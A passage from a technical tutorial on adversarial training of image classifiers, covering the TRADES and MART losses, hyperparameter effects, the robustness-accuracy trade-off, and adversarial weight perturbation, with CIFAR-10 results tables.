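Here λ is a weight like β, whereas λ in the TRADES paper is 1/β. The first term is the cross-entropy on the attacked image, and the second penalises the strongest wrong class. With the attacked probabilities in the table, these two terms are 1.204 and 0.916. The KL divergence is now multiplied by 1 − P_y, the total probability that the model assigns to the wrong classes on the clean image. With λ = 5, the KL divergence has a weight of 5 × 0.20 = 1 for the correctly classified cat and 5 × 0.80 = 4 for the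 misclassified one. In TRADES with β = 6, its weight is 6 for both images.

MART thus puts the most weight on matching clean and attacked predictions when the clean prediction is wrong, which is where Dong and colleagues consider matching harmful. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because MART also compares the attacked prediction with the label, so it does not rely on the wrong clean prediction alone. TRADES compares the attacked prediction only with the clean one.

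### The original settings

For their main CIFAR-10 experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained WRN-34-10 as follows:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Perturbation limit ε | 0.031 |
| Attack step size α | 0.007 |
| Attack steps K | 10 |
| Learning rate | 0.1 |
| Batch size | 128 images |
| Length of training | 100 epochs |
| β | 1 or 6 |

One epoch is 391 updates. Later work has kept much of this setup. *TASER* (2026), a paper on a smoothness penalty, uses β = 6 and ten steps for TRADES, but with a step size of 2/255 and ε = 8/255. It also uses λ = 5, as in the MART example. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) sets β = 5 and halves ε to 4/255. It adds several newer training techniques, including averaging the weights over time.

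The original limit of 0.031 is slightly below 8/255, which is 0.0314, and allows a change of 7.9 levels instead of 8 on the 0–255 scale. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports that TRADES, when trained and tested at the same limit, averaged 54.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 0.031 and 53.94% at 8/255. The difference of a third of a point is small, but some papers report improvements of about that size.

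### Details that alter the result

Pang and colleagues were puzzled that PGD adversarial training with early stopping could match TRADES on benchmarks, since the TRADES code already stopped early. They compared the settings of 21 published methods and found little agreement, with training lengths ranging from 30 to 300 epochs. The TRADES code and the code of Rice and colleagues differed in weight decay, the attack's starting point and the batch normalisation mode. Pang and colleagues estimated that the differences between these two sets of defaults could change robust accuracy by about five points.

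To find out which details mattered, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 with PGD adversarial training and changed one setting at a time. They measured robust accuracy with PGD-10 and AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, then checked the main findings on TRADES.

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each update, had the largest effect. The TRADES code used 2 × 10⁻⁴, while Rice and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁴.

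| Method and network | Weight decay | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, WRN-34-10 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| PGD training, WRN-34-10 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| PGD training, WRN-34-10 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| TRADES, WRN-34-10 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 85.17% | 54.58% | 51.54% |
| TRADES, WRN-34-10 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 85.48% | 57.45% | 53.80% |
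| TRADES, WRN-34-20 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 85.48% | 53.21% | 50.59% |
| TRADES, WRN-34-20 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.43% | 57.91% | 54.39% |

Weight decay largely explains why PGD training had seemed to beat TRADES. People had been comparing PGD training at the higher weight decay with TRADES at the lower one, and PGD training does win that comparison. At equal weight decay, TRADES on WRN-34-10 beats PGD training under AutoAttack by 2.8 or 1.6 points, depending on the weight decay. Weight decay hardly changes clean accuracy, so anyone who tunes a model on clean images alone will miss the effect. The differences are also well beyond chance, since the standard deviation under AutoAttack was 0.10 points over five runs of TRADES on WRN-34-10 at the higher weight decay.

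Batch normalisation rescales a layer's outputs using their mean and variance. In train mode, the network computes these statistics from the current batch and also updates a running average for use at test time. In eval mode, it uses the stored average without updating it. If the attack runs in train mode, every intermediate image it produces affects the running average. Zhang and colleagues ran their attack in eval mode, and Pang and colleagues recommend doing so. Across six architectures trained with PGD, eval mode raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points and changed robust accuracy by less than 0.6 points. For TRADES on WRN-34-10 with the higher weight decay, it raised clean accuracy by 1.4 points and did not change accuracy under AutoAttack.

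Rice and colleagues start the attack at a point drawn uniformly from the whole box around the image, while TRADES starts almost at the centre. The effect of this difference is unknown. Pang and colleagues list it but did not test it separately.

"Early stopping" refers to two practices with very different results. The first is ending training before robust overfitting sets in. The TRADES code does this by lowering the learning rate at epoch 75 and stopping at epoch 76, although the paper gives 100 epochs. Pang and colleagues treat this as a sensible default. The second is cutting the attack short for some images during training. On ResNet-18, this raised clean accuracy from 82.5% to about 86%, but lowered robust accuracy by less than one point under PGD-10 and by two points or more under AutoAttack.

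Among the other settings, the choice of optimiser had a large effect. A ResNet-18 trained using Adam scored 44.0% under AutoAttack, against 48.5% using stochastic gradient descent with momentum. Gradually raising the learning rate or ε at the start of training made almost no difference. Pang and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to other datasets. Even so, effects of two to five points are several times ADV-COMP-SUM's 0.6-point lead over TRADES on CIFAR-10, so a comparison between two losses is unreliable unless the other settings match.

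### Faults to look for

Most mistakes in a TRADES implementation raise no error message, and training appears to go normally.

- The KL term may be too small. By default, PyTorch's *KLDivLoss* averages over classes as well as images, which divides the true value by 10 on CIFAR-10 and by 100 on CIFAR-100. A β of 6 then acts like 0.6 or 0.06. The option "batchmean" gives the correct value. Inside the attack the scale doesn't matter, because the sign step discards it.
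- The same function expects the logarithms of the attacked probabilities first and the plain clean probabilities second. If someone passes plain probabilities in both places, the cat example comes out at −0.95. A true KL divergence is never negative, so it is worth logging the term separately.
- A robustness term that stays at exactly zero suggests that the attack started at x without noise. The model is then getting ordinary training.
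- The limit ε may be in the wrong units. The official code expects pixel values between 0 and 1. If the data loader has already divided them by a standard deviation of 0.25, an ε of 0.031 allows a change of only two levels out of 255 instead of eight.
- After an attack in eval mode, the network has to return to train mode for the update, or the batch-normalisation averages never change.
- The clean prediction should be frozen during the attack but not during the update. Freezing it in both places removes half of the robustness term's gradient and leaves a different method from the published one.
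- A high PGD score can be false even when the code is right. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) found that some runs overstate their robustness, and links this to gradient masking.

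## Choosing how much weight to give robustness

Once a TRADES implementation works, the main remaining decision is the value of β. Zhang and colleagues trained the same network at ten values of β to measure how much robust accuracy each increase gains and how much clean accuracy it loses. They then chose 1 and 6 for their main experiments.

### The price of a robust point

The experiments used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031 and measured robust accuracy with PGD-20. The table lists seven of the ten values. Its last column shows how many points of clean accuracy were lost for each point of robust accuracy gained, relative to the row above.

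| β | Clean | PGD-20 | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | – |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 0.16 |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 0.37 |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 0.51 |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 0.97 |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% | 1.59 |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 3.03 |

The first gains in robust accuracy sacrifice little clean accuracy per point, but later gains sacrifice more. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.30 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.15, so about 0.24 clean points are lost per robust point gained. From β = 1 to β = 5, this ratio is about 0.89, with 5.29 clean points lost and 5.96 robust points gained. The ratio of 3.03 for the last step is very rough, because robust accuracy rises by only 0.39 points and the standard deviations are 0.19 and 0.33. Together, the two steps from β = 3 to β = 5 lower clean accuracy by 2.10 points and raise robust accuracy by 0.97.

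A larger network offers a better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. WRN-34-10 scored 88.64% clean and 49.14% under PGD-20 at β = 1, and 84.92% and 56.61% at β = 6, so it lost about 0.50 points of clean accuracy for each point of robust accuracy gained. At β = 6, it has nearly the same clean accuracy as ResNet-18 at β = 2, but its robust accuracy is eight points higher. No change of β on ResNet-18 gains that much robust accuracy at a similar clean accuracy.

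The attack used for testing can reverse which value of β looks better. Under L-BFGS, an older and weaker attack, the same WRN-34-10 scored 84.41% at β = 1 and 81.58% at β = 6. L-BFGS rarely succeeds against either model, so these figures mostly reflect clean accuracy. Tuning β against it would give too low a value.

On handwritten digits, increasing robustness barely reduces clean accuracy. With a small convolutional network on MNIST at ε = 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lifted robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered clean accuracy from 99.41% to 99.16%, a loss of about 0.05 points of clean accuracy for each point of robust accuracy gained. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the task is easier.

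The best β also depends on the training data and the exact loss, so a value from someone else's recipe is only a starting point. In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) trained WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with a million computer-generated extra images and with squared error in place of KL divergence. Lowering β from the usual 6 to 4 raised clean accuracy from 86.64% to 87.89%, while accuracy under AutoAttack stayed at about 61%. At β = 3, clean accuracy was 88.60%, about two points higher than at β = 6, and accuracy under AutoAttack was still 60.89%.

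### The gap to ordinary training

The sweep begins at β = 0.1, so it doesn't show how much clean accuracy drops when switching from ordinary to adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues also trained WRN-34-10 in the ordinary way and got 95.29% clean accuracy. TRADES is 6.65 percentage points below that at β = 1 and 10.37 points below at β = 6.

Papers on robust training often omit this comparison. Bunzel (2026) made it in *VanillaBench* for 184 robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard by looking up the accuracy of ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture. For ℓ∞ attacks at ε = 8/255, the mean gap in clean accuracy was 7.59 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.47 points on CIFAR-100.

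Many of these matches are approximate. Some networks popular in adversarial training have no published ordinary accuracy, so Bunzel uses that of a related network. For example, WRN-40-8 is the proxy for the much larger WRN-70-16. Proxies make up 55 of the 96 matches on CIFAR-10 and 28 of the 38 on CIFAR-100. With exact matches only, the mean gap is 7.92 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.96 on CIFAR-100.

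The proxies hardly affect the CIFAR-10 figure, but the CIFAR-100 figure looks inflated. The most robust of these models on CIFAR-100 is a WRN-70-16 with 75.13% clean accuracy and a stated gap of 20.21 points, which implies an ordinary accuracy of 95.34%. That matches the accuracy of WRN-40-8 on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. Against Bunzel's CIFAR-100 reference of 80.75% for WRN-28-10, the gap would be under six points. The exact-match mean of 13.96 is safer, although it rests on only ten models.

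These averages don't isolate the effect of TRADES because they mix many training methods and about a quarter of the models used extra data, which probably narrows the gap. Among exact matches on CIFAR-10, the gap ranges from 2.18 to 15.76 points.

### Setting β from the cost of errors

A price is worth paying only if errors under attack matter enough. Suppose a system receives *a* attacked images for every ordinary one, and a mistake on an attacked image costs *c* times as much as an ordinary mistake. The cost per ordinary image, counted in ordinary mistakes, is then

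$$(1-A_{\text{clean}}) + a\,c\,(1-A_{\text{rob}})$$

where the two A's are clean and robust accuracy. Raising β lowers this cost as long as the price of a robust point is below *ac*.

Suppose one attacked image arrives for every 20 ordinary ones and a mistake on it counts 15 times as much, so *ac* = 15/20 = 0.75. On the ResNet-18 sweep, going from β = 1 to β = 2 loses 0.51 points of clean accuracy for each point of robust accuracy gained. That is below 0.75, so the step is worth taking. The next step loses 0.97 points, which is too much. For 1,000 ordinary and 50 attacked images, the total weighted error is 545 at β = 1, 536 at β = 2 and 539 at β = 3. These differences are small, so the exact choice of β hardly matters near the best value.

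If a mistake under attack did 40 times as much harm, *ac* would be 2 and the best value would be β = 4. If *ac* is very small, robust training may not be worth it. An ordinary WRN-34-10 has almost no robust accuracy, so moving to TRADES at β = 1 loses 6.65 clean points and gains about 49 robust points, or 0.14 clean points lost per robust point gained. If *ac* is below 0.14, ordinary training is the better of the two.

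This calculation assumes that every attacker knows the whole network and attacks as well as PGD-20 does. Weaker attackers succeed less often, which makes robustness worth less. Attackers may also try more often when they succeed, so *a* can depend on the model. The sweep should use the trainer's own network and a set of held-out validation images, because choosing β on the test images makes the result look better than it is. Very low values of β need extra checks, since they can make training unstable and robust accuracy misleading.

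Some improvements involve no trade-off, such as the higher weight decay in the *Bag of Tricks* experiments, and it makes sense to adopt them before tuning β.

### Whether the trade-off is inherent

Researchers disagree about whether a better method could avoid the loss of clean accuracy. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, no method can avoid it, however much training data it uses. A classifier with a clean error of δ on that task has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ, so the limit is 19% at 99% clean accuracy and 76% at 96% clean accuracy.

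The tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy in this task is very different from the one on CIFAR-10, and it does not reproduce the tradeoff that trainers actually face. Lowering clean accuracy from 99% to 95% raises the maximum possible robust accuracy by 76 points, a loss of about 0.05 clean points for each point gained.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), including TRADES first author Hongyang Zhang, argue that classes in image datasets are far enough apart that accuracy and robustness need not conflict. In the artificial task, by contrast, the two classes overlap once an attacker can move inputs by ε, and in the striped example they touch. The closest training images of different classes were 0.212 apart on CIFAR-10, nearly seven times the usual ε of 0.031, and 0.094 apart on SVHN after Yang and colleagues removed three faulty examples.

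If the classes are more than 2ε apart, a perfectly robust and accurate classifier exists. An attacker can move an image by at most ε, so it stays within ε of its own class and more than ε from every other class. Assigning each image to the nearest class is therefore always correct. Yang and colleagues conclude that current training methods cause the trade-off. They found large gaps between training and test accuracy for TRADES and other robust methods. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed the gap for TRADES and improved both clean and robust accuracy.

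The classifier in Yang and colleagues' proof depends on every image that could belong to each class, but they acknowledge that their measurements cover only the images in the datasets. Separation is also easy to satisfy. Two different photographs nearly always differ by more than 2ε, or 16 levels out of 255, in at least one of their 3,072 values, and the ℓ∞ distance is the largest such difference. Photographs with randomly assigned labels would therefore mostly pass the same test, yet nobody could learn to predict those labels on new images. Separation shows that a good classifier exists, but not that 50,000 images are enough to find it.

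Tsipras and colleagues anticipated a related objection, that people are both accurate and robust. They replied that people score below neural networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people ignore. They added that even where a perfect classifier exists, a network may get part of its accuracy from such features and will lose that part when robust training stops it from using them.

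#### Too little data

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) explains how the tradeoff can arise even when the best classifier is both accurate and robust, because there are too few training examples to find it. The paper proves that extra training examples can raise clean error even when every label is correct.

Adding a correct training example can increase a model's error, even in a linear model with three weights. Suppose the first two weights have true values 1 and 0, and the only training example is (0, 0, 1), which gives no information about either. Training picks the smallest weights that fit, so it sets both to 0. If we add the example (1, 1, 0) with its correct output, 1, training sets both to 0.5. This moves the first weight closer to its true value and the second further away. If the first two inputs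 have variances of 1 and 10 across the population, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 + 10 × 0.25 = 2.75. With enough examples to determine every weight, the error would be zero.

Adversarial training also adds correctly labelled examples, so the same thing could happen there. Raghunathan and colleagues found support for this on CIFAR-10, where the clean-accuracy gap between adversarial and ordinary training shrinks as the number of labelled images grows. That looks like the opposite of what Tsipras and colleagues found, which was that the gap appeared only as the training set grew. The two findings may describe different parts of one curve. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Min and colleagues in which, for a weak enough attacker, the gap first widens with more data and then closes, while for a strong attacker it never closes. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training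 images, too few to tell which case applies.

Raghunathan and colleagues' remedy is robust self-training, which several papers had proposed in 2019 to improve robustness. The trainer first trains an ordinary model on the labelled images and uses it to label a large set of unlabelled ones, then trains a second model robustly on both sets. They proved that, for noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, the second model's clean error is no higher than the first's and its robust error equals its clean error. They tested the method with WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, using 500,000 unlabelled images and a 20-step gradient attack at ε = 8/255.

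| Training | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary self-training | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| PGD adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD adversarial training with robust self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES with robust self-training | 89.7% | 63.1% |

With the added unlabelled images, TRADES gained 5.7 points of clean accuracy and 7.7 points of robust accuracy, so a good part of its usual loss of clean accuracy comes from a shortage of data. But its clean accuracy was still 6.7 points below that of ordinary self-training on the same images, so the theorem's result of no loss in clean accuracy did not carry over to the neural network at this ε.

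#### The wrong target

Pang, Lin and colleagues blame part of the trade-off on the loss. PGD adversarial training pushes the model to give the same probabilities everywhere within ε of an image. Suppose the true probability of "cat" is 0.9 for one photograph and 0.7 for a slightly blurrier version within ε of it. A model that outputs exactly 0.9 and 0.7 is correct on both, but the loss penalises it for the change. They argue that the top class should stay the same within ε but the probabilities can change. TRADES has the same bias, since its robustness term is lowest when the model's predictions for the original and perturbed images are identical.

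The proposed alternative, SCORE, compares each prediction with the true class probabilities at the attacked image, so a model that predicts those probabilities exactly has zero loss. Nobody knows the true probabilities for real images, so SCORE can't be minimised directly. But if the measure of difference obeys the triangle inequality, SCORE differs from the usual adversarial loss by at most a constant C, which is the largest change in the true probabilities within ε of an image, averaged over images. Lowering the usual loss helps until that loss reaches C. Below C, the model's predictions are smoother than the true probabilities, and SCORE can rise again.

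KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality. Plain distances do, but they trained poorly, so Pang, Lin and colleagues replaced KL divergence with squared error, the square of a distance. For TRADES on ResNet-18 with β = 6, the change raised clean accuracy from 81.47% to 83.50% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.14% to 49.44%. Only the clean gain is far larger than the variation over five runs. The comparison is also imperfect because the squared-error runs used half the learning rate, and β = 6 puts a different effective weight on squared error than on KL divergence. Sweeping β for both losses would show whether squared error gives a better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

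This argument cannot settle the dispute with Tsipras and colleagues, because it assumes that the true class never changes within ε, and in their task the more likely class can change. Pang, Lin and colleagues also concede that a trade-off remains in practice when training data are limited. For CIFAR-10, the shrinking gap and the results of robust self-training are the best evidence that much of the loss of clean accuracy is avoidable, although no one has yet avoided all of it.

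### Changing the loss or the attack

Other methods aim to improve the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy using only the original training images. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, change the training attack. PGD normally runs for a fixed number of steps, even after the network has misclassified the image, and can push the image deep into the region of another class. Fitting such images together with the clean images of that class distorts the decision boundary. Their method, friendly adversarial training, stops the attack when the network first misclassifies the image, or up to three steps later. The attacks take few steps early in training and more as the network becomes more robust.

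Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, studied training images near the decision boundary, which the network classifies correctly but an attack with a tenth of the usual ε can flip. Weakening the attack on these images hardly changed robust accuracy and could improve clean accuracy, but weakening it on other images seriously reduced robustness. Their method, RAAT, therefore uses a smaller, fixed perturbation only for images near the boundary. It also adds a loss term based on two randomly altered copies of each image, such as different crops. RAAT attacks both copies, blends the results, and trains the network so that its prediction for the blend matches the same blend of its predictions for the two clean copies.

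The table compares both methods with TRADES. Each cell gives clean accuracy first and robust accuracy second.

| Method, data and network | Attack | TRADES | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly training, β = 1, CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | PGD-20 | 88.64% / 49.14% | 89.94% / 49.70% |
| Friendly training, β = 6, CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | PGD-20 | 84.92% / 56.61% | 86.60% / 55.98% |
| RAAT, CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 79.67% / 47.62% | 83.69% / 47.94% |
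| RAAT, CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | AutoAttack | 85.35% / 51.88% | 87.54% / 51.76% |
| RAAT, CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 55.39% / 24.51% | 58.53% / 25.65% |
| RAAT, CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | AutoAttack | 59.51% / 27.71% | 59.89% / 27.81% |

The gains from friendly training look doubtful under a stronger test. Zhang, Xu and colleagues copied the TRADES results from the original paper instead of training both methods under the same settings. In the *Bag of Tricks* experiments, stopping the training attack early reduced robustness more when measured with AutoAttack than with PGD-10. Pang, Lin and colleagues list a WRN-34-10 trained with the friendly method at 84.52% clean accuracy and 53.51% under AutoAttack. Plain TRADES with the higher weight decay reached 85.48% and 53.80% on the same architecture. Even the best clean accuracy that Zhang, Xu and colleagues report is more than five points below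 the 95.29% of ordinary training, although they conclude that robustness need not compromise clean accuracy.

Wang and colleagues retrained TRADES and averaged three runs, so their comparison is better matched. On CIFAR-10, RAAT raises clean accuracy by four points on ResNet-18 and two on WRN-28-10, with almost no change under AutoAttack. An earlier method, Cons-AT, achieves most of the ResNet-18 gain by training the model to give similar predictions for two attacked copies of an image. It reached 83.42% clean and 47.72% under AutoAttack in the same tests, and RAAT's lead over it is about the size of the variation between runs. Wang and colleagues' TRADES baseline is also weak. Pang, Lin and colleagues got 81.47% clean and 49.14% under AutoAttack from TRADES on ResNet-18, and their squared-error version nearly equals RAAT's clean accuracy and scores 1.5 points higher under AutoAttack.

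In 2024, Cui, Tian and colleagues introduced another change to the loss, the decoupled KL loss. It splits the KL divergence into a weighted squared error and a cross-entropy, so a trainer can adjust the two parts separately.

Wang and colleagues rank RAAT against published methods by the average of clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack, which is the same as setting *ac* to 1 in the cost formula. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, RAAT comes first with an average of 42.09%. MAIL, a 2021 method with 60.74% clean accuracy and 22.44% under AutoAttack, averages 41.59%, but it would rank above RAAT if *ac* were 0.5.

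## Adding adversarial weight perturbation

AWP is designed to reduce the gap between robust accuracy in training and in testing, which tuning β does not fix. It is aimed especially at the part of the gap that develops late in training.

### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Rice and colleagues found that networks can become less robust on test images when adversarial training goes on for too long. In ordinary training, networks rarely get worse on test images with longer training, so trainers usually let them run. On CIFAR-10, the test robust accuracy of Rice and colleagues' network under PGD-10 rose to 56.8% just after they first lowered the learning rate, at epoch 100. It then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while robustness on the training images kept improving. The fall was 6.6 points on SVHN and 6.7 on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it was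 22.8 points at ε = 4/255.

TRADES also overfits. When Rice and colleagues ran the published TRADES code to the end, robust accuracy fell from a peak of 55.9% to 49.4%. Lowering the learning rate more gradually made the robust accuracy curves smoother and their peaks lower, but accuracy still fell by the end of training. Wider networks were more robust both at their peak and at the end, but also overfitted.

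The simplest remedy is early stopping, or keeping the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy. Rice and colleagues chose this checkpoint using 1,000 images held out from the training set, to avoid choosing it on the test images. With PreAct ResNet-18, it reached 53.1% robust accuracy, against 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on the test images. They also tried penalties on large weights and two ways of altering the training images, but none of these clearly beat early stopping. Only combining early stopping with extra unlabelled images clearly beat early stopping alone, reaching 59.8%.

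Early stopping leaves much of the training run unused. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang trained a PreAct ResNet-18 for 200 epochs. Its robust accuracy on test images peaked at epoch 103, and around then it withstood PGD-10 on only about 60% of its training images. By the final epoch, robust accuracy was 84% on training images and 43% on test images. They introduced adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) to get the benefit of the later epochs without the loss of robustness on new images.

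### The weight loss landscape

The weight loss landscape describes how the loss changes when the weights change and the training images stay the same. The landscape is flat if small weight changes barely affect the loss, and sharp if they raise it steeply. Flatness might help because training and test images give slightly different landscapes, so the best weights for one are not quite the best for the other. This mismatch hardly raises the test loss when the landscape is flat, but it can raise it a lot when the landscape is sharp.

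Wu and colleagues drew the landscape by moving the trained weights w in a random direction d and recording the adversarial loss at each distance s:

$$g(s) = \rho(w + s\,d), \qquad \rho(w) = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(w, x_i', y_i)$$

They rescaled the random direction d so each of its filters had the same norm as the corresponding filter in the network. Ten random directions gave curves of nearly the same shape.

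Each point on the curve needs a new attack, because an adversarial image exploits the weaknesses of one set of weights, and other weights have somewhat different weaknesses. Suppose the loss at w is 1.5. At w + sd, the old attacked images may give a loss of 1.6, while a new PGD attack would find images with a loss of 2.5. Reusing the old images therefore makes the landscape look much flatter than it is. Two earlier groups had reused their attacked images and failed to find a link between flatness and robustness on new images.

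Wu and colleagues generated new attacks at every point in the landscape and found that flatter landscapes went with smaller gaps between training and test robust accuracy. The landscape of PreAct ResNet-18 was flat up to about epoch 103 and became sharper as the gap widened. The same happened with two other architectures, on SVHN and CIFAR-100, and with two other learning rate schedules. TRADES, MART and early stopping all had flatter landscapes and smaller gaps than plain PGD adversarial training. But early stopping had the flattest landscape and not the highest test robust accuracy, because its training robust accuracy was low and a flat landscape only helps the robustness learned in training carry over to test data.

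### The objective and the limit on the weights

AWP adds the sharpness of the landscape to the loss. If v is a change to the weights, sharpness is ρ(w + v) − ρ(w), and adding it to ρ(w) leaves only ρ(w + v). With the worst allowed v, the goal is

$$\min_w \max_{v}\; \rho(w+v) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|v_l\| \le \gamma \|w_l\| \ \text{ for every layer } l$$

Training now involves two maximizations. The first finds a separate perturbation for each image. The second finds a single weight perturbation v that raises the average loss of the whole batch, because all images share the same weights.

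The norm of each layer's perturbation is limited to a fraction γ of the norm of that layer's weights. For example, in a layer with 10,000 weights and a norm of 20, a typical weight has a size of 0.2. With γ = 0.005, the norm of the perturbation can be at most 0.1. If the change is spread evenly, each weight moves by 0.001, or 0.5% of its typical size.

A fixed limit would not work as well, because a network's weights can be rescaled without changing what it computes. With the common ReLU activation, multiplying one layer by 10 and dividing the next by 10 gives the same outputs. If both layers started with a norm of 20, a fixed limit of 0.1 would allow a change of 0.05% in the first and 5% in the second after this rescaling. The relative limit allows 0.5% in both.

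### One training step

The default algorithm for AT-AWP, which adds AWP to PGD adversarial training, works as follows on each batch:

1. Attack the images with PGD-10 against the current weights w.
2. Compute the gradient of the batch's adversarial loss with respect to the weights. In each layer, set v to a step of length γ‖w_l‖ in the direction of that gradient.
3. Move the network to w + v and compute the gradient again on the same attacked images.
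4. Take the usual training step with this second gradient, then subtract v.

The last two steps amount to

$$w \leftarrow (w+v) - \eta\,\nabla \rho_B(w+v) - v \;=\; w - \eta\,\nabla \rho_B(w+v)$$

where η is the learning rate and ρ_B is the adversarial loss on the batch. The perturbation itself therefore never stays in the network. It only changes the place at which the trainer measures the gradient.

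Suppose a layer has just two weights, (3, 4), so its norm is 5. With γ = 0.01, the norm of the perturbation v can be at most 0.05. If the first gradient is (0.6, −0.8), then v is (0.03, −0.04) and the perturbed weights are (3.03, 3.96). If the gradient there is (0.7, −0.9), applying it to the original weights with a learning rate of 0.1 gives (2.93, 4.09). An update without AWP would have given (2.94, 4.08). Where the loss landscape is flat, the two gradients are almost the same and AWP changes little. Where it is sharp, they differ more, and the update tends to lead away from the sharp region.

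Step 1 generates the attacked images using the weights w, so they are not fully adversarial for the perturbed weights w + v. The same shortcut made the earlier measurements of the loss landscape unreliable, but it does less harm here because v is small and lasts for only one update. Repeating the attack and the weight perturbation two or three times per batch brought only small gains. The default of one round per batch adds about 8% to training time.

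TRADES-AWP uses the same four steps with the TRADES loss:

$$\min_w \max_v \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \Big[ -\ln f_{w+v}(x_i)_{y_i} + \beta \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_{w+v}(x_i)\,\|\,f_{w+v}(x_i')\big)\Big]$$

The attack on the images still raises only the KL divergence. The weight perturbation raises the whole TRADES loss, including the cross-entropy on clean images, and it changes the predictions on both clean and attacked images.

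### Sharpness-aware minimisation

A few months after AWP, Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) proposed a very similar method for ordinary training, SAM, in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*. It minimises the largest loss within a radius r of the current weights. Each update moves the weights a distance r along the gradient, computes a second gradient there and applies it to the original weights. Foret and colleagues ignore the perturbation's dependence on the weights. Accounting for it gave worse results in an initial experiment.

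In *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022) call SAM and AWP almost identical. SAM uses clean images, while AWP uses adversarial ones. SAM also limits the perturbation with a single radius for all the weights together (0.05 is a good default), instead of a fraction of each layer's norm as in AWP.

SAM improves clean accuracy when models are trained on clean images. With basic data augmentation, it cut the test error of WRN-28-10 from 3.5% to 2.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 18.8% to 16.5% on CIFAR-100. A SAM update needs two gradients, so Foret and colleagues allowed the runs without SAM twice as many epochs to make the computation comparable. In adversarial training, weight perturbation affects clean accuracy less consistently.

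### Results

Wu and colleagues first compared PGD adversarial training with and without AWP on PreAct ResNet-18. They trained each network for 200 epochs, tested it with PGD-20 at ε = 8/255 and averaged the results over five runs. "Best" is the checkpoint with the highest test robust accuracy, and the clean accuracy is from the same checkpoint.

| Data and method | Clean | Best, PGD-20 | Last, PGD-20 |
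|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 85.57% | 52.79% | 44.44% |
| CIFAR-10, AT-AWP | 82.00% | 55.39% | 54.73% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD training | 56.33% | 27.22% | 20.82% |
| CIFAR-100, AT-AWP | 54.19% | 30.71% | 30.28% |
| SVHN, PGD training | 92.18% | 53.36% | 44.49% |
| SVHN, AT-AWP | 93.85% | 59.12% | 55.87% |

On CIFAR-10, the fall from the best checkpoint to the last shrinks from 8.35 points to 0.66, so AWP removes nearly all the robust overfitting there. On SVHN a fall of more than three points remains. The gain of 10.29 points at the last CIFAR-10 checkpoint overstates the benefit for anyone who would have stopped early. The fair comparison is between the best checkpoints, where AWP adds 2.60 points. (Wu and colleagues picked these on the test images, but the experiment of Rice and colleagues suggests that this matters little.)

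The gain of 2.60 points in robust accuracy comes with a loss of 3.57 points in clean accuracy, or 1.37 clean points lost per robust point gained. This is a poor ratio, close to that of TRADES on ResNet-18 when β goes from 3 to 4. On CIFAR-100 the ratio is 0.61, and on SVHN clean accuracy rises. Clean accuracy also rises on all three datasets under the ℓ2 norm, which limits the overall size of the perturbation instead of its largest entry.

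The larger networks fare better. Wu and colleagues trained WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with γ = 0.005 and tested it with AutoAttack as well.

| Method | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 86.07% | 56.10% | 52.60% |
| AT-AWP | 85.57% | 58.14% | 54.04% |
| TRADES | 84.65% | 56.33% | 53.08% |
| TRADES-AWP | 85.36% | 59.27% | 56.17% |
| MART | 84.17% | 58.56% | 51.10% |
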